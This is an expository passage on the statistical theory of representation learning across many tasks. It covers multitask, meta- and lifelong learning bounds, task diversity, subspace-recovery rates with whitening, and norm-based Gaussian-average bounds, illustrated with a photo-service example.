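The improper learner needs about a millionth as many examples as the proper one in the same setting. Aliakbarpour and colleagues leave open whether a proper learner could match it, so the gap may be due more to the available proofs than to the problem. A good representation can also be easier to find under task diversity conditions, which these distribution-free bounds don't assume.

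Until somebody closes the gap, the small number applies only if a service keeps every user's photographs indefinitely and retrains for each new user, which may not suit the service. The proper bounds apply to the usual practice of training once, freezing the representation and fitting only a final layer for new users.

Guaranteeing a low error with high probability, rather than only on average, also takes more examples. Markov's inequality converts a bound on the expected error into a high-probability bound, because a non-negative quantity exceeds c/2 times its average with probability at most 2/c. Keeping the excess error to at most 0.1 with 90% probability requires c = 20 and a multitask learner with ε = 0.005. In the agnostic setting, that multiplies the number of examples by about 400.

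### From metalearning back to multitask learning

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose we have a metalearner and a closed list of t tasks. We let Q be the uniform distribution over the list, draw t tasks from it with replacement, and give the metalearner n examples for each draw. Then we apply the resulting procedure to every task on the list, using n_new further examples from each.

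Drawing tasks with replacement picks some of them several times, and the metalearner needs fresh examples each time. Counting how often the most-drawn task comes up is like counting the balls in the fullest bin after throwing t balls at random into t bins. With probability at least 1 − 1/c, no task comes up more than about 2·ln(ct) times. For a thousand tasks and c = 20, that is about 20 times, so each task needs about 20n + n_new examples.

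So when each task has enough examples for a good classifier, multitask learning and improper metalearning have the same sample complexity up to constants and a logarithm. The reductions aren't useful for metalearning with k + 2 examples, because multitask learning is impossible with so few. The k + 2 result moves the marginal cost of order k/ε² from the training tasks to n_new.

In all of these bounds, more training data improves the representation but does not change how quickly the error on a new task falls with that task's own examples. With the representation fixed, that part of the excess error shrinks as √(k/n_new). Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, object that this does not match experience with pre-trained models, which learn new tasks more efficiently when pre-trained on more data. They analyse regression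 and choose the representation that minimises the complexity of the most complex predictor any training task needs. The error on a new task then falls roughly as a power of n_new, and the exponent improves with n, the number of examples per training task.

The exponent approaches its ideal value slowly. In the best case that Fukuchi and colleagues' theorem covers, the gap shrinks as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples per training task to a million only halves it. They also leave open the problem of constructing concrete classes of representations that satisfy their conditions.

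### Tasks that arrive one at a time

Metalearning has a training phase separate from later use. A new service cannot have one, because its users arrive one after another and each expects a working classifier straight away. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* analyses this setting, called *lifelong learning*, for general classes H and F.

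The tasks can come in any order, even one that an adversary chooses. The learner may request more examples for the current task but cannot return to earlier tasks, although it can store some of their data. It must keep the excess error below ε on *every* task, with probability at least 1 − δ overall. This setting has no distribution Q, so early tasks need not be representative of later ones.

*Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) distinguishes this kind of problem from *online metalearning*, which also takes tasks in sequence but learns a good starting point for training. A common starting point helps when the tasks' best models lie close together, but tasks that share a representation can have best models that are far apart.

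The lifelong algorithm learns a first representation ĥ from the first task. For every later task, it does the following:

1. It draws a small sample, of order k/ε² for linear classes, and fits only a task-specific predictor on top of ĥ.
2. If the training error is close enough to the lowest achievable error, it returns this predictor and moves on.
3. Otherwise it draws a large sample from the task and adds it to a memory. It then learns a new ĥ by fitting all the stored tasks together, and returns the predictor that goes with it.

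The number of samples needed depends on how often the test in step 2 can fail. Each failure means that ĥ fitted all the stored tasks but not the new one. The *task-eluder dimension*, named after the older eluder dimension, is the greatest length of a sequence of tasks in which every task can cause such a failure. More precisely, for each task in the sequence, some wrong representation must have total excess error of at most ε on the earlier tasks but excess error above ε/2 on this task for every choice of predictor.

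For linear regression with k shared features, the task-eluder dimension is at most of order k·log(1/ε). Roughly, each failure reveals a direction of the representation that the learner had missed, and there are only k directions. An adversary can delay these failures but cannot add more.

Now we can work out the total. The small samples cost kt/ε² over t tasks. About k tasks fail the test, and their stored samples must be large enough to keep the *sum* of their excess errors below ε, so the average over these k tasks must be below ε/k. This replaces 1/ε² by k²/ε² in the multitask bound. That bound has dk parameters for the representation and k² for the k predictors, and since k is at most d, the total is of order

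(kt + dk³)/ε²,

up to logarithms. The marginal cost is the same as when all tasks are available from the start, but the fixed cost is k² times as large. In the running example it rises from a million examples to 100 million. Sharing needs fewer examples than separate learning once

t > dk³/(d − k),

which is about 1,010 tasks, compared with about 10 for a closed list. Memory does not grow with t, because the learner stores only the tasks that failed the test.

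The factor k² may be partly an artefact of the analysis, but it can't be reduced just by requiring a small excess error on each stored task instead of a small sum. The paper shows that under this weaker requirement, an infinite sequence of surprising tasks exists even for noiseless linear classification, so the number of failures would have no bound. The paper suggests looking for a condition between the two.

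In experiments with artificial data, the algorithm still worked with a smaller sample for each failed task, without the extra factor of about k. The experiments used 50 logistic regression tasks with d = 10. At the lowest noise level, the algorithm learned a representation 3 times on average for k = 3, 5.1 times for k = 5 and 8 times for k = 8, counting the first task.

Two further experiments also used 50 tasks in a sequence, each of which was to tell one class of images from five others. On handwritten digits with 128 features, the algorithm learned a representation 4.9 times on average and kept the test error below 5% on every task. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network of 11 million parameters and 256 features, it learned a representation 8 times and kept the error below 15%. These counts are far below the number of features. However, both data sets have only ten classes, so the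 50 tasks overlap heavily, and a sequence of more distinct tasks could cause more failures.

The theory needs stronger assumptions than the distribution-free bounds for halfspaces. All tasks must have the same input distribution, the model must be correct apart from label noise, and the learner must be given each task's noise level. If a predictor on ĥ has an error of 20%, the cause could be noisy labels, which no representation can fix, or a missing feature, which calls for a new representation. In linear regression, telling the two apart takes at least on the order of √d examples, even when the missing feature accounts for most of the error. A learner given only an upper limit on the noise can still guarantee an error at most ε above that limit. Earlier analyses, by Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Santosh Vempala in 2015 and by Xinyuan Cao, Weiyang Liu and Vempala in 2022, avoided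 the difficulty by assuming noiseless labels.

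## Checking that the tasks together reveal the shared structure

The distribution-free bounds for new tasks assume only that old and new tasks come from the same source. Let t be the number of training tasks. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021) recounts a result by Andreas Maurer and colleagues that, under this assumption alone, the error on a new task cannot in general fall faster than 1/√t, or 1/t in the realizable setting, however many examples each training task has.

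For example, suppose a fraction 1/t of all tasks need a feature that the other tasks don't use. The chance that none of the t training tasks needs this feature is (1 − 1/t)^t, or about 37%. In that case, the learned representation lacks the feature and fails on a fraction 1/t of new tasks, even if n is unlimited.

One can get past this limit by assuming *task diversity*, meaning that the training tasks together use every direction of the shared representation. A few dozen training tasks can then be enough if each has many examples.

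### Directions that no training task uses

Suppose that one of the photo service's ten features describes hair colour, and that every current user's friends all have the same hair colour. Each user's classifier then gives this feature a weight of zero. If we replace the feature with any other function of the photograph, the replacement also gets a weight of zero, so no prediction for a current user changes. The average error on the training tasks can therefore be as low as we like even when one feature is arbitrary, which is why the multitask bounds do not involve diversity.

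If a new user's friends differ mainly in hair colour, the frozen representation lacks the feature needed to tell them apart. More photographs from the existing users would not help, because their labels don't depend on hair colour.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this observation into a general definition. For any candidate representation, take the best predictor that each training task can build on it, and average the excess errors. Then find the excess error of the best predictor for the least favourable new task. The training tasks have diversity ν if, for every candidate representation, the error on the least favourable new task is at most 1/ν times the training average. (The full definition also allows a small additive error.)

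Write m for n_new, the number of examples from the new task, and C(·) for the complexity of a class. Their bound on the excess error of the new task is then, up to logarithmic factors,

(1/ν)·√((C(H) + t·C(F))/(nt)) + √(C(F)/m).

The first square root bounds the average error on the training tasks, even if those tasks are not diverse. Diversity affects the bound only through the factor 1/ν, which converts this average into a guarantee for any new task, provided ν is not zero.

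Some papers use "task diversity" differently. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) uses it for variation *outside* the shared subspace, too much of which is harmful. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), it means drawing the training tasks from several distributions instead of one.

### Linear regression with a common subspace

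The sharpest results concern labels that are numbers. In task j, the label is

y = c_j·x + noise,

where c_j is the task's vector of d weights and the noise has variance 1. As with the shared halfspaces, every c_j is a combination of the k rows of a matrix B, so all the task vectors lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Assume that they have length at most 1 and that the inputs have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The excess squared error of an estimate ĉ is then the squared distance between ĉ and the true vector.

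Du and colleagues analysed the natural procedure in two stages. The learner first fits B and all the task-specific weights to the nt training examples by least squares. It then keeps B and fits only k weights to the m examples of the new task. Under diversity, the expected excess error on the new task is of order

dk/(nt) + k/m,

up to a logarithmic factor. The fixed term is dk/(nt), because B has dk entries and all nt examples help to estimate them. The marginal term is k/m. To bring each below ε, the service needs dk/ε training examples in total and k/ε examples from the new task. The dependence is 1/ε and not 1/ε² because ε is now a squared error.

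With d = 1000, k = 10 and fifty training tasks of 4,000 examples each, the fixed term is 10,000/200,000 = 0.05. With 200 examples from the new task, the marginal term is also 0.05. Learning the new task alone gives an error of order d/m, so it would take 10,000 examples to reach the same total of 0.1.

This rate has several conditions. Du and colleagues require n to be well above d, which means that each training task already has enough data for a rough estimate of its own. They also assume that the new task's vector is random and favours no direction. For a fixed new task, which might lie in the worst-estimated direction, their bound rises to

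dk²/(nt) + k²/n + k/m,

or 0.575 in the example.

The inputs matter as well as the weights. Du and colleagues' theorem requires the inputs of most training tasks to vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) uses a related condition for a pre-trained representation, that any value the features can take in the new task must also be possible in the training tasks. It calls this a strong assumption for unstructured data. If all current users take their photographs in daylight, a model may learn little from them about the features of a face at night, however diverse the users' friends are.

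In concurrent work, *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) showed that n need not exceed d when the inputs are Gaussian. With enough tasks, a constant number of examples per task is sufficient, even though that is too few to learn any single task alone. Their bound, dk²/(nt) + k/m for balanced tasks, holds for every new task in the subspace. They also proved the first lower bounds on the error of any method for recovering the subspace.

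### One number for diversity

In this linear setting, we can measure diversity with the average outer product of the task vectors:

Σ = (1/t) Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the average of (c_j·u)² over the tasks, so it measures how strongly the tasks use direction u. If the task vectors span all k dimensions of the shared subspace, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, written λ, is the strength of the least-used direction in that subspace. If they span fewer than k dimensions, some shared direction has strength zero, and no amount of data from these tasks can recover it.

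The k eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the task vectors, which is at most 1. So λ is at most 1/k, and it reaches 1/k only when all the vectors have length 1 and the tasks use every direction equally.

The diversity ν is at least λ. To see this, suppose the learned subspace is slightly tilted, and let s be the sine of the largest angle between it and the true subspace. Then some unit vector w, perpendicular to the learned subspace, has a projection of length s onto the true subspace. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of that projection. A predictor built on the learned subspace has no component along w, so task j has an excess error of at least (c_j·w)² = s²·(c_j·u)². Averaged over the tasks, this is at least λs². For a new task of length at most 1, the best predictor on the learned subspace has an excess error of at most s². The excess error on any new task is therefore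 at most 1/λ times the training average.

This also explains the weaker bound for a fixed new task. By the parameter count, the average error on the training tasks is of order (dk + kt)/(nt). Dividing by λ = 1/k gives dk²/(nt) + k²/n, the two terms added to k/m in the bound of Du and colleagues. The term k²/n doesn't shrink as t grows, which would mean that additional tasks eventually stop helping.

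This conclusion is too pessimistic because much of the average training error comes from noise in the task-specific weights, which moves each estimated vector within the subspace without tilting the subspace itself. A sharper bound requires estimating the tilt s directly.

The same idea applies when a task's predictor is a matrix instead of a vector. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* uses such a diversity condition for predictions about dynamical systems, and its measure of diversity also depends on how much the shared output features vary.

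### How accurately the data determine the subspace

Cai and colleagues, whose threshold for small samples came up in the choice between more tasks and more examples, determined how s depends on λ. For t tasks with n examples each, it is of order

√(d/(λnt)) + √(d/(λ²n²t)),

as long as this is below 1. A simplified model, which they also analyse, explains both terms. Replace the data of each task by an estimate z_j = c_j + e_j, where the d coordinates of the error e_j are independent with variance 1/n. The learner averages the outer products z_j z_jᵀ and takes the k leading eigenvectors.

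Let u be the weakest direction in the true subspace and v a direction outside it. The estimate of u tilts towards v if the average of (z_j·u)(z_j·v) is not zero. No task uses v, so z_j·v is just the error e_j·v, and the average splits into two parts:

- The average of (c_j·u)(e_j·v) multiplies signal by noise. Its variance is λ/(nt).
- The average of (e_j·u)(e_j·v) multiplies noise by noise. Its variance is 1/(n²t).

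There are about d outside directions, so the two parts have total lengths of about √(dλ/(nt)) and √(d/(n²t)). The noise adds about the same amount, 1/n, to the eigenvalue of every direction, so the eigenvalue of u exceeds those of the outside directions by about λ. Dividing the two lengths by λ gives the two terms of the formula, which we call the signal term and the noise term.

The noise term is 1/√(nλ) times the signal term, so the two are equal when nλ = 1, which means n = k for balanced tasks. The noise term dominates when nλ is below 1. When nλ is above 1, the signal term dominates and s² is about d/(λnt), where λnt acts as the effective number of examples about the weakest direction.

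Earlier upper bounds were looser for unbalanced tasks. The method of Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan has an error of up to √(d/(λ²nt)). Niu and colleagues reduced this to √(λ₁d/(λ²nt)) plus the noise term, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Their bound was already optimal for balanced tasks, where λ₁ and λ are similar, but for unbalanced tasks it exceeded their own lower bound by a factor of up to √(λ₁/λ). Cai and colleagues showed that the lower bound is achievable, so how strongly the tasks use the other directions doesn't affect the rate.

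### Conditions for regression and classification

For linear regression, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants if the inputs of every task vary in all d directions, n is at least a constant multiple of d, and k is at least of order log t. The method needs n to be at least d because it starts with a separate least-squares fit for each task.

For binary classification, Cai and colleagues proved both the upper bound and the first lower bound. The inputs are Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates, and the label is positive with probability g(c_j·x), where g is a smooth curve such as the logistic function. Here n can be far below d. For logistic labels, the upper bound holds with as few as two examples per task, but the matching lower bound requires n to be at least of order k.

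The learner needs two examples from the same task because the lower-bound construction gives the weakest direction a random, unknown sign in each task. The sign is positive in half the tasks and negative in the rest, so single examples from different tasks cancel. Only comparing examples within a task reveals the direction. The number of pairs in a task grows as n², which is why the noise term contains n².

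With d = 1000, k = 10, λ = 0.1 and n = 2, the squares of the two terms add up to 30,000/t, so about 300,000 tasks would bring s² down to 0.1, ignoring constants. The distribution-free method for halfspaces required 12 examples from each of about 10²¹ tasks. The two targets differ, but most of the difference in the number of tasks comes from the assumptions of Gaussian inputs and diverse tasks.

The classification result requires g to be smooth, so it doesn't cover the noiseless halfspaces of the VC bounds, whose labels jump at the boundary. The labels it does cover are very noisy. The task vectors have length at most 1, so the score c_j·x is usually between −1 and 1, which puts the logistic probability of a positive label between 27% and 73%.

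Cai and colleagues also treat numerical labels of the form g(c_j·x) plus noise. There the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

### Why correlated inputs need whitening

The simplified model assumes that errors in different coordinates are independent. A least-squares fit violates this assumption when the inputs are correlated. An error along u then tends to occur with an error along v, so the average of (e_j·u)(e_j·v) no longer approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

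Cai and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. Every task has the vector (1/√n, 0), so the true subspace is the first axis. The inputs are such that the errors in the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5. As t grows, the average outer product of the estimates approaches

(1/n) × [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

The leading eigenvector of this matrix makes an angle of 22.5 degrees with the first axis, so s tends to 0.38 instead of zero. Adding tasks does not correct this, but adding examples per task does, because the tilt is of order 1/(nλ), and nλ is only 1 in this example.

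The remedy is *whitening*, a linear change of coordinates that makes the average error equally large in all directions and uncorrelated between them. The learner computes this change from the inputs, applies it to every task's estimate, finds the leading eigenvectors and transforms them back.

In a simulation with d = 20, n = 40 and eigenvalues of 0.3 and 0.1, Cai and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 200 to 204,800. Without whitening, s levelled off near 0.20, but with whitening it fell to 0.0054. The formula, with all constants set to 1, gives 0.0074.

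Another simulation tested whether the scaling of s changes at nλ = 1, using 50,000 tasks with d = 5 and n = 1000 and varying nλ from 0.01 to 100. In theory, s should fall in proportion to λ^(−1) below the threshold and λ^(−1/2) above it. The fitted exponents were −0.91 and −0.54. In a third simulation, with logistic labels, strengthening the stronger of two directions reduced the error at first but then made little difference. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the error substantially.

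### One rare direction among many tasks

Suppose t − 1 tasks all have the same unit vector and the remaining task has a unit vector perpendicular to it. Then k = 2, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 − 1/t and 1/t, and λ = 1/t. The signal term becomes

√(d/(λnt)) = √(d/n),

and t has dropped out. The effective number of examples, λnt, is n, because only one task has any information about the rare direction. The learner recovers that direction about as accurately as if it had seen the rare task alone. Further copies of the common task don't make the rare direction any cheaper to learn.

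The noise term, √(dt)/n, grows with t. The table shows both terms for d = 1000 and n = 10,000, with the upper bound of Niu and colleagues for comparison. Constants and logarithms are omitted.

| Tasks | λ | Signal term | Noise term | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 | none below 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.10 | none below 1 |
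| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.32 | none below 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.32 | 1.00 | none below 1 |

Since s cannot exceed 1, the earlier bound gives no information once there are about a dozen tasks or more. The new rate, the sum of the signal and noise terms, stays below 1 until t is about 47,000. In a simulation of this design with d = 20, n = 400 and between 50 and 1,600 tasks, the measured error followed the new rate more closely than the old one, which rose too quickly. Cai and colleagues fitted both curves to the first measured point, so the comparison tests their shapes but not their constants.

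Once t exceeds n, additional common tasks make the guarantee worse. A lower bound shows that this is unavoidable for the hardest problem with λ = 1/t, where many tasks may each use the weak direction slightly. In the example, however, a learner could detect that one estimated vector lies far from the others and take the rare direction from that task alone.

Adding rare tasks does help. With r of them, λ is r/t and the signal term is √(d/(rn)). Going from one rare task to ten reduces this term from 0.32 to 0.10, whether there are a hundred common tasks or a thousand.

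How much a weak direction matters depends on who the new users are. If they resemble the current ones, only one in t needs the rare direction. That user's excess error is of order d/n, which adds only d/(nt) to the average over new users. In the table's setting with a thousand tasks, this is 0.0001. A service that needs only a low average error can therefore ignore the rare direction, but if it promises good results to *every* new user, the error it can guarantee depends on λ.

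### How many pooled examples a new task needs

A new task that fits k weights on the learned subspace has an excess error of order k/m + s². When nλ is above 1, this is

k/m + d/(λnt).

In the balanced case, the task vectors have length 1 and use all directions equally, so λ = 1/k and the fixed term is dk/(nt). This recovers the rate of Du and colleagues, but now for every new task in the subspace and not just for a random one. The fixed term matches the marginal term k/m when

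nt = dm.

The number of features k cancels because it multiplies both terms. For d = 1000 and m = 200, the training tasks must supply 200,000 examples in total. If the service later asks each new user for 400 examples to lower the error, it should also double the pool of training examples, because otherwise the error in the representation will dominate.

Unbalanced tasks require nt = dm/(λk). The next table gives nt for d = 1000, k = 10 and m = 200, again without constants.

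| Weakest direction λ | Pooled examples nt | Examples per task above which this holds, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (balanced) | 200,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 20,000,000 | 1,000 |

If each task has fewer examples than the last column shows, the noise term dominates and the pool must be larger, of order dm/(λ²kn). Balanced tasks with two examples each would need a pool of a million examples, five times as many as in the first row.

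The earlier condition for gaining from a shared representation extends to unbalanced tasks. If k is much smaller than d, a new user gains only when d/(λnt) is below the d/m of learning alone, which means that

m < λnt.

For balanced tasks, the limit is again nt/k. In the rare-direction example, λnt is n, so a new user who needs the rare direction gains only if they have fewer examples than the one training task that uses it. A user with more examples than the limit does worse with the frozen representation than by learning alone, which practitioners call negative transfer. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan had already derived such a condition from their looser bound. For balanced tasks, their condition required nt to exceed k²m, while the newer one requires it to exceed only km. With k = 10 and m = 2,000, that lowers the requirement from 200,000 pooled examples to 20,000.

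### Inspecting the spectrum of the task vectors

The training data contain information about λ, which is unknown in advance. We can estimate a weight vector for each task, average the outer products of the estimates and look at the eigenvalues of the average in decreasing order. If ten are large and similar and the rest are much smaller, the tasks probably share ten directions and use them about equally. A gradual decline suggests that some directions are used by only a few tasks.

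The eigenvalues also contain noise. If each coordinate of an estimated vector has an error variance of q, noise alone produces eigenvalues that, by a formula of Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur from 1967, lie roughly between

q·(1 − √(d/t))² and q·(1 + √(d/t))²

when t is at least d. A shared direction shows up only if its λ is clearly above q·√(d/t).

When n is below d, a separate least-squares fit for each task is impossible, but if the inputs are uncorrelated, each task's vector can be estimated by the average of y·x over its examples. With noise of variance 1 and task vectors of length 1, q is then about 2/n. For balanced tasks with d = 1000, k = 10 and n = 20, λ and q are both 0.1. With 1,000 tasks, the noise eigenvalues range from 0 to 0.4, and the ten true directions can't be distinguished from the noise. With 100,000 tasks, the noise eigenvalues range only from 0.08 to 0.12, and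 those of the true directions are clearly higher, at about 0.2. When n is small, a spectrum that looks flat may therefore mean only that there are too few tasks.

Niu and colleagues remove part of the noise by splitting each task's examples into two halves, computing one estimate from each half and multiplying the two. The halves have independent errors, so the product of their errors averages to zero and no longer adds q to every eigenvalue. The method needs at least two examples per task. Random fluctuations remain, so a sufficiently weak direction still can't be detected.

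Cai and colleagues assume that k is known and leave open how to estimate it while keeping the sharp rate. In practice, the service has to estimate k by deciding which of the smaller eigenvalues belong to real directions. If k is too low, the service drops the weakest direction, and new users who need it get poor results. If k is too high, both the fixed and the marginal cost rise.

When a weak direction u appears in the spectrum, the tasks with the largest values of (ĉ_j·u)² are the ones that use it. More examples from these tasks, or more tasks like them, improve the estimate of u, while more data from typical tasks do little for it. If sample sizes differ, each outer product should be weighted by the task's number of examples, as Niu and colleagues do, so that a rare task with a large sample counts for more.

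A direction that no training task uses cannot appear in the spectrum, however large n and t are. Ten strong, equal eigenvalues show that the current users cover ten directions well, but the next user may need a direction outside those ten.

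## Estimating the costs with margins, norms and neural networks

Counting dimensions can greatly overstate how many examples a problem needs. Suppose the photo service uses raw images of d = 1,000,000 numbers instead of descriptions of 1,000 numbers. With k = 10 features, the fixed cost dk/ε² rises a thousandfold, even if neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and the extra numbers add almost no information. The same problem arises with neural networks, many of which have far more weights than training examples and still predict well. In such cases the dimension-based bounds are correct but too high to be useful. Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, and on the observed inputs.

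### Fitting random labels

Take n inputs and toss a fair coin for each, giving labels σ_i of +1 or −1. The Rademacher average of a class is the expected value of

max over f of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i),

which measures how well the class can fit pure noise on these inputs. If a class of classifiers shatters the sample, one of them matches every coin toss and the average is 1. A class with a single function has an average of 0. For a class of VC dimension v, the average is at most of order √(v/n) whatever the inputs are, but on favourable inputs it can be far smaller. The Gaussian average, written G, replaces the coin tosses with independent standard normal numbers and usually leaves out the factor 1/n.

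Consider linear predictors w·x whose weight vector has length at most B. The best fit to the coin tosses points w along the sum of the σ_i x_i, so the maximum is B/n times the length of that sum. The tosses are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared length is nτ, where τ is the average squared length of the inputs. The Rademacher average is therefore at most

B·√(τ/n),

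and the dimension d has dropped out.

A small G guarantees that training results carry over to new data. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, restates the standard result for functions with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true average ≤ sample average + √(2π)·G/n + √(9·ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

To use this for classification, we need a loss that changes gradually with the score. The truncated hinge loss is 1 for an input on the wrong side of the boundary and 0 for one on the right side with a score of at least 1, and it falls linearly in between. It is never below the classification error. With weights of length at most B, only inputs at a distance of at least 1/B from the boundary can have zero loss, so 1/B is the margin. Narrower margins therefore require a larger B.

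### The bound for a shared representation

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, applied this approach to t tasks with n examples each. Their learner picks the representation and the predictors with the lowest average training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average excess loss is at most

c₁·L·G(H)/(nt) + c₂·Q·S/(n√t) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/(nt)),

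where c₁ and c₂ are universal constants.

The representation term, c₁·L·G(H)/(nt), is the part of the bound due to learning h. G(H) measures how well the k features of some h in H can fit random numbers on all nt inputs, and L limits how fast a task's predictor can change with the features. For many classes G(H) grows as √(nt), so the term shrinks as 1/√(nt) and approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, even if n stays small.

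The predictor term, c₂·Q·S/(n√t), is the cost of learning the task-specific predictors. Q measures the richness of the class F, and S is the largest norm of the vector of all feature values on the training inputs. Because S is normally of order √(nt), the number of tasks cancels and the term falls only as 1/√n. The term can be much smaller when features are specific, that is, when each is close to zero on most inputs. The remaining term, which contains the confidence δ, is usually negligible.

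For linear features and linear predictors of length at most B, the main terms become

c₁·B·k·√(τ/(nt)) + c₂·B·√(kμ/n).

Here μ is the largest mean square of the inputs along any single direction. The ratio τ/μ acts as an effective dimension of the data. Inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere have τ = 1 and μ = 1/d, so their effective dimension is d. If nearly all the variation lies in fifty directions, the effective dimension is about fifty, regardless of how many coordinates each input has. The same bound covers some two-layer networks, in which each feature passes through a nonlinear function that changes gradually.

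With very many tasks, only the predictor term remains. Dividing it by the usual bound for separate learning, B·√(τ/n), gives the square root of the ratio of k to the effective dimension. If the data already have an effective dimension of about k, sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

For new tasks, the representation term falls only as 1/√t, because more examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks.

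### How the chain rule separates the costs

The bound needs the Gaussian average of the composite class, but the learner chooses the predictors and the representation together. If the predictors were fixed, the average could grow by at most the factor L. The chain rule that Maurer proved in 2014 extends this to predictors chosen from a class. Let Y be the set of all lists of feature values that representations in H can produce on the sample, and F(Y) the set of resulting predictions. Then

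G(F(Y)) ≤ C₁·L·G(Y) + C₂·D(Y)·R(F) + G(F(y₀)).

D(Y) is the diameter of Y, and y₀ is any member of Y. R(F) measures how well predictors in F can fit random numbers with difference quotients, where each quotient is the difference between a predictor's outputs on two lists of features divided by the distance between the lists. The richness of H enters through G(Y), and that of F through R(F) and G(F(y₀)).

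To apply the rule to t tasks, we put the feature values of all tasks into one list. We choose a predictor separately for each task, so R(F) for the whole list is a sum over tasks. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by √t·Q. The diameter is at most 2S, so the middle term is of order √t·Q·S, and dividing by the nt examples gives the predictor term. If H contains the representation that outputs zero everywhere and every predictor maps zero to zero, choosing that representation as y₀ makes the last term zero.

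The constants C₁ and C₂ are large because the proof relies on Michel Talagrand's theory of majorizing measures, and Maurer calls the result preliminary for this reason. The bound for new tasks avoids the chain rule and has small explicit constants. In 2015 there was no version of the chain rule for Rademacher averages. *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (2023) supplied one, without the extra logarithmic factor that a direct conversion from the Gaussian rule would add.

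### Norms compared with dimensions

We get a fixed cost and a marginal cost from the bound by requiring each of its main terms to be at most about ε. The table compares these costs with those from the agnostic VC result for linear classes, leaving out constants. The example uses d = 1,000,000, k = 10, B = 20, and inputs of length 1 with an effective dimension of 50.

| Estimate | Fixed cost times ε² | Marginal cost times ε² | In the example |
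|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | dk | k | 10,000,000 and 10 |
| Norms | k²B²τ | kB²μ | 40,000 and 80 |

For a thousand tasks, the total before the factor 1/ε² is about 10 million under the dimension-based estimate and 120,000 under the norm-based one. The norm-based estimate is lower because it replaces d with kB²τ. At d = 1,000, the dimension-based estimate would be lower, since dk would be only 10,000.

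The VC bound compares the learner's error with the lowest classification error in the class, while the norm bound compares it with the lowest hinge loss. In the example, even a halfspace that makes no mistakes has a hinge loss of about 0.14 if its scores are roughly Gaussian, because some inputs lie within the margin. Raising B to 200 reduces this loss to 0.014 but multiplies both costs by 100.

The fixed cost also seems to fade more slowly in a plot of error against the number of tasks than in a count of examples. The two descriptions agree, but error falls as one over the square root of the sample size. Suppose the representation and predictor terms in the error bound are equal at 1,000 tasks. At 100,000 tasks with the same n, the representation term is a tenth of the predictor term, while the number of examples each task must supply for the representation is a hundredth of the number it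 must supply for the predictor. The sum of two square roots is at most √2 times the square root of the sum, so adding the costs before or after taking roots changes the sample size by at most a factor of two.

In the realizable setting, bounds based on covering numbers can guarantee that the error falls almost as fast as 1/n. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their technique, which uses Gaussian averages, does not easily give this rate. In the agnostic setting, however, it improves on Baxter's covering numbers because it avoids the factor of ln(1/ε) that is added to the sample size when a class is covered more finely as ε shrinks.

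### Halfspaces: when sharing provably wins

Maurer and colleagues also compared their bound for new tasks with a limit on what separate learning can achieve. In this comparison, inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and labels contain no noise. Each task is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, and the weight vectors of all tasks lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. Each training task and each new task has n examples.

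The limit on separate learning applies to every method whose answer rotates when the data rotate. This includes support vector machines and other kernel methods but not the Lasso, which favours weight vectors with many zeros. For n below d, such a method has an error of at least

(1/π)·(√((d − n)/d) − √(ln(1/δ)/d))

with probability at least 1 − δ. When n is far below d, this is close to 1/π, or 32%.

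For shared learning, the correct halfspace has a hinge loss of at most √d/(2B), and the representation and predictor terms both grow in proportion to B. Choosing the best B gives a bound of

2.24·√(k·√(d/t) + √(k/n)),

plus a small confidence term. (The paper prints a constant smaller by a factor of √2 than this minimisation gives.) Sharing has the advantage when n is well above k but well below d, and t is well above k²d. A larger n helps the shared method until n approaches d, where separate learning also becomes accurate.

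The regime is numerically much narrower than these conditions suggest. Even with unlimited tasks, the shared bound drops below 32% only when n exceeds about 2,450k. For k = 10 that is 24,500 examples, and d has to be larger still, so this comparison gives no guarantee for the photo service, where d = 1,000. With d = 100,000, k = 2 and n = 20,000, about 12 billion tasks are necessary. Halving the target error multiplies the required n by 16, because the margin shrinks along with the error. The VC bounds are far better for noiseless halfspaces, where the margin assumption fails for inputs close to the boundary.

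Maurer and colleagues ran simulations with d = 50 and k = 2 or 5, varying both n and t from 5 to 150 and testing each classifier on 1,000 fresh inputs per task. Sharing helped in a pattern that closely matched the theoretical one, but at sizes many orders of magnitude smaller. They attribute this gap partly to loose estimates that accumulate in both bounds. With enough tasks, the learned features were close to the true ones even for small n.

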